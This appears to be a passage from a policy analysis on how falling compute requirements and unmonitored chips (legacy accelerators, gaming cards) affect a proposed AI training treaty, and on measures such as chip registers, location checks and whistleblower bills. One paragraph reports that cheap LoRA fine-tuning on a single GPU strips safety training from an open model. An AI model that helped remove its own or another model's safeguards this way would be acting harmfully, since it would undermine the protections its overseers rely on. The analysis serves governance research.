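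The true rate may be lower, because developers who used the best methods also tended to have the most compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Correcting for this might cut the estimated total gain for 2012 to 2023 from 22,000-fold to about 2,200-fold, according to work by Whitfill that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Spread over eleven years, that correction would lower the yearly factor only from 2.5 to 2.0.

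Most newer estimates are higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a later figure from Ho and others of about 6 a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60, with the top figure coming from MIRI. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning training and other improvements that developers now make after pretraining.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the older halving time of 8.4 months, and finds a similar rate for the cost of running models once it removes the effect of better hardware. A factor of 3 is a reasonable cautious estimate for large training runs, but a government planning around it should allow for the real rate being two or three times as high.

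### What OpenAI's loss record adds

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining loss of its models on the company's internal code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving major open problems in mathematics in 2026. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older, and that rapid improvement began with GPT-5.3.

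METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws suggest that the decline should have slowed.

This doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times faster, because a developer can lower the loss with a better method or a bigger computer, and the loss alone doesn't show which was responsible. Suppose a new model is as good as one that would have taken ten times the compute of last year's model using last year's methods. If the developer used five times as much compute as last year, better methods contributed a factor of 2, and if the developer used twice as much, they contributed a factor of 5. Someone with a fixed number of gaming cards can benefit only from the better methods.

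OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, without separating the two, and less to automation. The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on a fairly small amount of text. The record is good evidence that the frontier is moving faster, but only weak evidence about the factor in Scher and colleagues' argument.

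OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could conceivably produce a rapid succession of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. Scher and colleagues worry about this kind of jump because it could make a cluster limit obsolete within months.

Pretraining loss also misses an important source of progress. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one number:

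| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI improved o1 and o3 mainly through reinforcement learning, which barely changed the loss. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. This makes unmonitored chips a greater concern, because reinforcement learning also tolerates slow connections better than other forms of training.

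### Gains at large scale may not reach small machines

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether improvements help small training runs as much as large ones. They removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of 2. Their gains also overlapped, so together they cut compute 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM (the older design that the transformer replaced), rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

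They then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, none with more than 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017, they estimated that the advantage was about 77-fold.

By their estimate, the improvements from 2012 to 2023 total less than a factor of 100 for small runs, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000. This works out to at most a factor of 1.5 a year. At that rate, the limit would take nearly 14 years to fall from 16 H100s to one RTX 5070.

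This is the best reason to think the argument's dates are too early, but it applies less to small clusters than it seems to. A two-year run of 10^24 FLOP on 16 H100s is far larger than anything in these experiments, and large enough for the transformer to show most of its advantage. The effect should become stronger as the threshold falls, because a run of 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP would benefit less from methods that work best at large scale. The limit might therefore shrink quickly at first and then more slowly.

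The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides evidence in the other direction. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard on the same hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a 33-fold speed-up since May 2024, over 82 steps. That is almost 6-fold a year over roughly two years. But an owner of mixed gaming cards couldn't expect the same improvement, because contestants can tune everything to one model and one type of machine, and part of the gain comes from using the chips more efficiently rather than from needing fewer operations.

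The two results differ too much to give one rate for small runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts different tests on a common scale to track progress, doesn't settle the question either, because its data cover too narrow a range of training compute. Scher and colleagues assume that small clusters benefit as much as large ones, which is plausible but unproven.

### The frontier and society's defences also move

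By the time a small cluster can train today's leading model, the largest developers will have much better ones. The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 145 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 159 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. That increase is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4o and o1 in Kaplan's comparison. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived.

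Whether older AI capabilities become less dangerous as the best models improve depends on the type of harm. A model that could break into most company networks in 2026 may be nearly useless for that in 2029 if defenders have used better models to find and fix the flaws. Heim and Koessler list such adaptation among the reasons to raise a compute threshold over time. They also note that better algorithms and cheaper chips bring more small developers above a fixed threshold, which makes it more expensive to enforce.

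Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, such as biological weapons, favour the attacker however well society prepares. Even where defence eventually wins, they expect a period in which attackers have the new capability and defenders haven't caught up. For example, patching software worldwide takes much longer than downloading a model.

Their reply is convincing for biological weapons and weaker for hacking. For superintelligence, the answer depends on whether large developers keep going. If they do, they will almost certainly build it years before anyone with a few gaming cards could, so small clusters won't be the main problem. If a treaty stops them, the most advanced models will stop improving and small clusters can catch up. The fall in the computing power needed for dangerous training therefore most threatens the kind of treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which is why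 their draft also restricts research.

### Modifying and running released models

Pretraining needs by far the most computing power of any use of unmonitored chips. The owner of a gaming card can also fine-tune an open-weight model (one whose developer has released the parameters for anyone to download) or just run it, and neither necessarily requires pooling chips.

Heim and Koessler found that **fine-tuning** usually takes about 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and up to about 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general model. For DeepSeek-V3, 1% would be 3 × 10^22 FLOP. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, sixteen H100s could do that in 22 days, while one RTX 4090 would need almost six years, even if the model fitted in its memory.

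Many useful changes take far less. Fine-tuning a model with 33 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about

6 × 33 billion × 10 million ≈ 2 × 10^18 FLOP,

or seven hours on an RTX 4090 at half its 16-bit speed. This is 5,000 times below the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval. Memory is no longer an obstacle at this size. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, fine-tuned a 33-billion-parameter model on a single consumer card in less than 12 hours. They rounded the model's parameters to 4 bits, kept them fixed, and trained only a small set of added numbers.

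Fine-tuning on this scale can't turn a weak model into a superintelligence, but it can remove safeguards. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did this with one GPU and less than $200 in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. Larger efforts after pretraining can also add capability, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that they can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. No limit on cluster size can prevent the cheap changes, so Scher and colleagues' draft targets only those that use more than 10^23 FLOP.

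**Running a model** takes even less computing power, but the chip needs enough memory to hold the model. At 4 bits per parameter, a 24 GB card can hold at most 48 billion parameters and a 32 GB RTX 5090 at most 64 billion. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a single RTX 5090 matched the leading models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers of small models may tune them to do well on tests, so the lag in practical use is probably longer.

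That estimate predates the fall in pretraining loss that OpenAI reported for 2026, which may have widened the gap. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance from open models fell about threefold a year, even after adjusting for cheaper hardware. If the lag is still no more than a year, a single gaming card can now run a model that scores about as well on tests as the leading models of late 2025.

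One card can run only a few copies of a model at a useful speed, so running thousands at once would take thousands of cards. Each card could run its own copy without fast links to the others, so the obstacles that make pooled pretraining very inefficient hardly apply.

Once a developer releases a dangerous model that fits on one card, a limit on training comes too late. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop before anyone trains such a model. Otherwise, governments would also have to control how people run AI, which the researchers expect to be more invasive. For gaming cards, the most urgent danger may depend more on which models large developers release than on how many FLOP the cards' owners can pool.

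## What could be done about chips already in circulation

Governments could bring many older data centre chips under monitoring with tools they already have, such as registers, inspections and rewards for informants. Gaming cards in private homes are much harder to cover, because most measures that would reach them involve watching millions of people who have nothing to do with AI training.

Rahman rated six measures by how well they would work against private developers and against states, and by the burden on everyone else:

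| Measure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
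| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement. They also assume a well-funded developer with data centre chips, so a "high" rating doesn't mean a measure would stop volunteers with gaming cards.

### Moving clusters into declared sites

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require owners to put every cluster above 16 H100e in a monitored facility. According to If Anyone Builds It, a website that publishes a version of the draft with a commentary, large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors could then count the chips and check what they were doing, or confirm that they were switched off.

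The authority would have to find the clusters first, which gets harder as they get smaller:

| Cluster size | How easy it is to find | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Easy | Size of the building, power use, public reports |
| 10,000 H100e | Probably fairly easy | Intelligence services |
| 1,000 H100e | Unclear | Reporting duties, sales records, interviews with technicians, police work |
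| Below 100 H100e | Possibly quite difficult | The same |

Finding the largest sites could take days or weeks. Moving the small clusters would take longer, because governments might have to build more space for them. The commentary suggests that a treaty could start with the largest sites, giving those above 100,000 H100e ten days to comply and those above 10,000 another thirty, but this would give states more time to hide chips.

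This measure would reach many legacy accelerators but almost no gaming cards. Universities would bear much of the burden. Of the nine Australian research institutions that published their GPU numbers, probably seven had clusters above the limit. Their researchers could keep working over the internet, but someone would have to pay for the move, and groups that must keep confidential data on site might have to change how they work.

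Small clusters are hard to find mainly when their owners hide them. Most universities would comply, and every cluster that moves into a declared site leaves fewer chips for a secret project to buy or borrow.

### Registers of chips and sales

A register would track chips instead of the buildings that house them. Fist and Grunewald proposed one in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). As Rahman describes it, owners would have to report which chips they held, and when they passed one on or took it out of service. Rahman expects a register to work especially well against scattered training runs, because these waste some computing power and so need more chips than a run in one data centre.

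Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Such sites may be hard to detect, and newer training methods let many of them work together, whereas only a few companies make the chips. An authority would first find out where the chips are, using owners' reports and inspections, and then make sure they stay there, for example with security cameras.

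With older chips, establishing where they are is the hard part, because the records of their resale are so scattered.

There are few enough chips for a government to register them. Nvidia has sold about 6 million A100s, H100s and H200s, including the Chinese versions, while American states register more than 280 million motor vehicles. Getting owners to register chips would be harder, because an A100 works just as well unregistered, whereas a car needs number plates to use the road. A government could forbid brokers and auction sites to sell unregistered chips. That would add chips to the register as they changed hands, but miss those that stayed with their owners.

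The sales monitoring in Scher and colleagues' draft is lighter and applies only above 1 H100e, so it would cover a server with eight A100s but no single gaming card. Dealers would do most of the paperwork, and ordinary buyers would hardly notice. The authority would need to add up each buyer's purchases from different dealers, much as financial regulators look for suspicious patterns across several payments. The draft does not require every chip to be registered, partly because Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to report new clusters.

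### Location checks and licences that expire

A chip with location verification can prove roughly where it is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a coded message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light,

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be less than 1,500 km away. Using several servers can narrow down its location. The method depends on keeping the chip's cryptographic key secret, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main security problem.

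This is precise enough to show that a chip has probably left the country, but not to identify the building it is in. It would help more with detecting smuggling than with finding A100s resold within the same city.

A chip with a time-limited licence stops working unless an authority regularly renews the licence, so a chip that disappears from the records eventually becomes useless. A related design lets chips exchange data at high speed only within an approved group. Both give a government power over computers that other people own, and a fault in the licensing system could disable chips in hospitals and businesses as well as those in illegal projects.

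Most existing chips have neither feature. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work began now, they would be common between about 2032 and 2034. Every chip sold without such features adds to the stock that is hard to track, and today's newest chips will be sold second-hand in the early 2030s.

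Researchers disagree about whether old chips can gain these features. Rahman thinks they can't unless they already have suitable firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. If Anyone Builds It estimates that retrofitting would take one to two years if authorities are already tracking the chips.

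That condition explains much of the disagreement. Technicians can attach a device only to a chip that has been found, such as one in a declared data centre. Retrofitting could make known chips cheaper to monitor, and owners might even get their clusters back from central sites, but it would do little about unknown chips.

### Counting memory as well as speed

Under a limit on speed alone, a cluster of A100s can have far more memory than a cluster of H100s, so Rahman proposes that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In Rahman's simulations, this requirement raises the cost of a secret run of 10^25 FLOP by about half. The developer would also need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model.

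The rule is easy to apply because manufacturers publish each chip's memory size. It would cover some university clusters that the speed limit does not. For example, the University of Sydney's 108 V100s have at least 1,728 GB of memory in total, since each V100 has either 16 or 32 GB.

Rahman considers the burden low because ordinary research workstations and single eight-GPU servers stay below the threshold. In one passage, however, Rahman puts the threshold at 4,000 GB, which would exempt Sydney and many other small clusters. The 1,280 GB threshold would burden universities more than the "low" rating suggests, because three servers with eight 80 GB A100s each would exceed it.

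The rule wouldn't affect gaming cards, because it counts only high-bandwidth memory, the type used in data centre chips. Gaming cards use a cheaper type.

### Informants, inspections and financial records

Whistleblower programmes work with any chip, however old. A developer who spreads hardware over hundreds of places needs people to buy, install and repair it, and any of them could report the project. Rahman takes as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation.

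People outside the project face almost no burden, apart from the occasional false accusation. The main weakness is that a programme in one country can't easily reach or protect employees of a foreign government, which is why Rahman rates its effectiveness against states as low. Rewards based on fines also give people little reason to report a project that has no money to pay the fines.

Inspections at short notice can produce evidence to support a suspicion, and what inspectors find at one site may lead them to others. Rahman points to the nuclear site inspections that the United States and Russia carried out under an arms treaty from 2011. Inspectors would need to visit all the suspected sites at the same time, because newer training methods can continue when some machines stop. Inspecting a private home would be a search, and inspecting a university or small firm would cause some disruption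 and put confidential work at risk.

Investigators could also check financial records for large hardware purchases. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a secret, scattered run would cost about $1.6 million at 10^24 FLOP, $31 million at 10^25 and $3.8 billion at 10^26, and expects purchases on this scale to be easy to detect. That is convincing for the two larger sums, but plenty of ordinary companies spend $1.6 million on computers. Financial records would therefore be much more useful for enforcing the EU threshold (10^25) and the Californian threshold (10^26) than for enforcing Scher and colleagues' ban (10^24).

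Rahman recommends using these measures together, drawing on Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). That paper sets out six independent layers of verification for large-scale AI, including whistleblower programmes and conventional intelligence work. If one layer fails, another may still reveal a violation.

Scher and Thiergart also recommend whistleblower programmes, but their main method is a sequence in which an authority locates the chips, sets aside sites that are too small to matter, and checks what the other sites compute. The later checks can't cover a chip that the authority never locates. The layered approach therefore suits chips already in circulation better than this sequence does, though fewer of its layers work for them because old chips lack the necessary security features.

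### Two chip bills before Congress

The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The act now depends on the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for the last half century, as Eastland notes.

A June version, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require security mechanisms on advanced chips that are exported or change hands abroad. Location checks would qualify, as would regular audits or confirmation from a trusted American company that all the chips are still in place. The text doesn't direct the department to require kill switches or physical changes to chips, so time-limited licences would need a different law.

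That version exempts chips that companies don't design or market for data centres, so it wouldn't cover gaming cards. The original bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), had no such exception and would have applied to exports of the RTX 4090, which the United States already controls. Eastland's sources say the bill changed little in the final negotiations, so the exception has probably survived.

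The June text doesn't distinguish used data centre chips from new ones. An A100 scores 4,992 on the export-control measure, just above the main limit of 4,800, so the rule would probably apply if someone exported a used one or sold it within a foreign country. A V100 scores 2,000 and would probably be exempt. Chips inside the United States would be exempt whatever their age.

The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman who fears that foreign buyers will turn to Chinese chips. Nvidia has since weakened the technical objection. Eastland reports that the company will require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track the location of its processors.

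Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill is too weak. The deadline for the first mechanisms was extended from 180 days to a year. Audits need only be "periodic", so owners might know when to expect them. The department is allowed but not required to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. For used chips, that record could be the most valuable part of the law, because it would show where to start looking after a resale.

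The **Stop Stealing our Chips Act** has made less progress. The Senate passed it without opposition on 20 May 2026. wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists the last action as "held at the desk", waiting for the House to act. If the House doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again with a new bill.

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30% of the fines collected, according to New Kerala's *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026). Rocco, in *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, adds that it would keep their identities confidential and protect them from retaliation. Because the rewards depend on a breach of export law, they would probably cover an illegal shipment of RTX 4090s or used A100s to China. They wouldn't cover a legal domestic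 sale or an undeclared training run, so Rahman wants a parallel programme for those.

A third bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees and contractors of AI companies who report dangers or violations of the law. It was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### Buying old chips back or scrapping them

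A government could also shrink the unmonitored stock by buying it. For legacy accelerators, this would be fairly cheap. If small firms and individuals hold the equivalent of 60,000 H100s, all in A100s, they have about 190,000 chips. Buying them would cost about $550 million at $2,900 each, a plausible price after four years, or $1.3 billion at the $7,000 each that Rahman assumes.

Buying gaming cards would cost far more. Even at an average of $100 each, all 300 million would cost $30 billion, and few owners would accept $100 for a recent card. At the current rate of sales, manufacturers would replace them within about five years.

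A voluntary buyback would mostly attract people who no longer want their chips, so someone planning a secret training run wouldn't sell. It would still make used chips scarcer and more expensive for that person. Universities and small firms that rely on cheap second-hand hardware would also have to pay more, unless the government offered them time on monitored machines in exchange.

Stopping chips from entering the second-hand market would be simpler. A rule requiring large cloud companies to scrap their retired H100s and H200s, or sell them only to registered owners, would affect a few dozen companies. If the rule took effect before most of these chips were resold, they would also still be easy to track, because they would not yet have spread to thousands of small owners.

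### The case against monitoring home computers

Shavit's ethical objection to policing personal computers is understandable. A home computer holds private messages, photographs, and medical and financial records. Software that could check for AI training would need deep access to the machine, which a government or a criminal could misuse.

Less direct methods also intrude on the home. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police had scanned a house with a thermal camera to look for heat from cannabis lamps, and the US Supreme Court ruled that they needed a warrant. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that a city's collection of detailed electricity data from homes was also a search. The court allowed the programme because the city was collecting the data to run its electricity service, not to look for crimes. A programme to find secret AI training could not be justified that way.

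Monitoring would also produce many false alarms. Ansari found no published error rate for detecting AI training from its power use, which can look much like that of other heavy computing. Suppose a method wrongly flagged only 1% of the world's 300 million gaming cards, and 10,000 owners were taking part in an illegal run. The method would flag about 3 million innocent owners, so at most one alarm in 300 would be correct.

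Training would also be hard to detect from internet traffic, because encryption hides what people send and a training run may use no more data than a busy household. Rahman also rejects limits on home internet speed, because they would have to be far below today's speeds to have much effect.

The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replies that location checks can protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. This claim is reasonable for a server in a foreign data centre, since the check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. But a gaming laptop travels with its owner, so checking the chip's location also reveals where the owner is.

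People who expect superintelligence to destroy humanity may think this is justified. States already require licences for some dangerous things that people keep at home, such as guns and explosives. But unlike a single gun, which can kill, a single gaming card adds almost nothing to a large training run. The harm one card can do comes mostly from modifying or running a released model, and to prevent that, a government would have to constantly inspect what people do with their computers.

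### Accepting a small unmonitored remainder

The alternative is to monitor the large clusters, register what is practical and tolerate the rest. Whether that is safe depends on how many owners might join the same training run. One H100e running at 24% of peak speed, the rate Pluralis's public network reached, performs about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP in two years. A pool of 67 H100e could reach 10^24 FLOP in that time, and 6,700 could reach 10^26.

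Suitable gaming cards that are switched on and idle might total 1.4 million H100e. One in 21,000 of them would be enough for the smaller run, and one in 210 for the larger. Outside contributors to Pluralis's network supplied only about 18 H100e. A government that worries about runs of 10^26 FLOP can probably accept the remainder for now, but one that wants to prevent runs of 10^24 has very little margin.

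A government can reduce the risk by regulating the organisers of training networks, or the payments to contributors, without monitoring the chips' owners. Networks that recruit strangers have to advertise, so their organisers are easy to find. Pluralis also ran the first and last layers of its model on its own machines. Networks that pay contributors need a way to send the money. This approach would stop working if somebody built the fully decentralised network that Long describes, which would have no organiser to regulate.

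### Restricting research into better algorithms

Scher and colleagues would tolerate small undeclared clusters only if governments also restricted research into better algorithms.

Even a ban that only partly worked could gain more time than any measure aimed at gaming cards themselves. After corresponding with Scher and his co-authors, Rahman assumed that algorithms would still improve by 50% a year under the treaty, instead of threefold. At that rate, the cluster limit would take nearly 14 years to fall from 16 H100s to one RTX 5070, instead of about five.

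The ban would hurt researchers and everyone who benefits from cheaper AI. Universities and small companies have the most to gain from methods that need fewer chips, and these methods also reduce electricity use. The ban's scope would also be hard to define, since Google DeepMind developed its low-communication training partly to cope with broken chips.

A ban could face legal challenges too. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Supporters of a ban can point to the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons design even when private researchers produce it. But a way to train a model with less computing power may look like ordinary mathematics or software engineering, which would make it harder for a government to recognise than a bomb design.

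Scher and colleagues argue that governments could enforce a ban on this research because so few people have the skills to do it. That argument weakens if AI models can do the research themselves. Governments would then have to control what existing models work on, including released models running on private computers. A ban also can't withdraw published methods such as DiLoCo, so it would have to start before the next large improvement to have its full effect.
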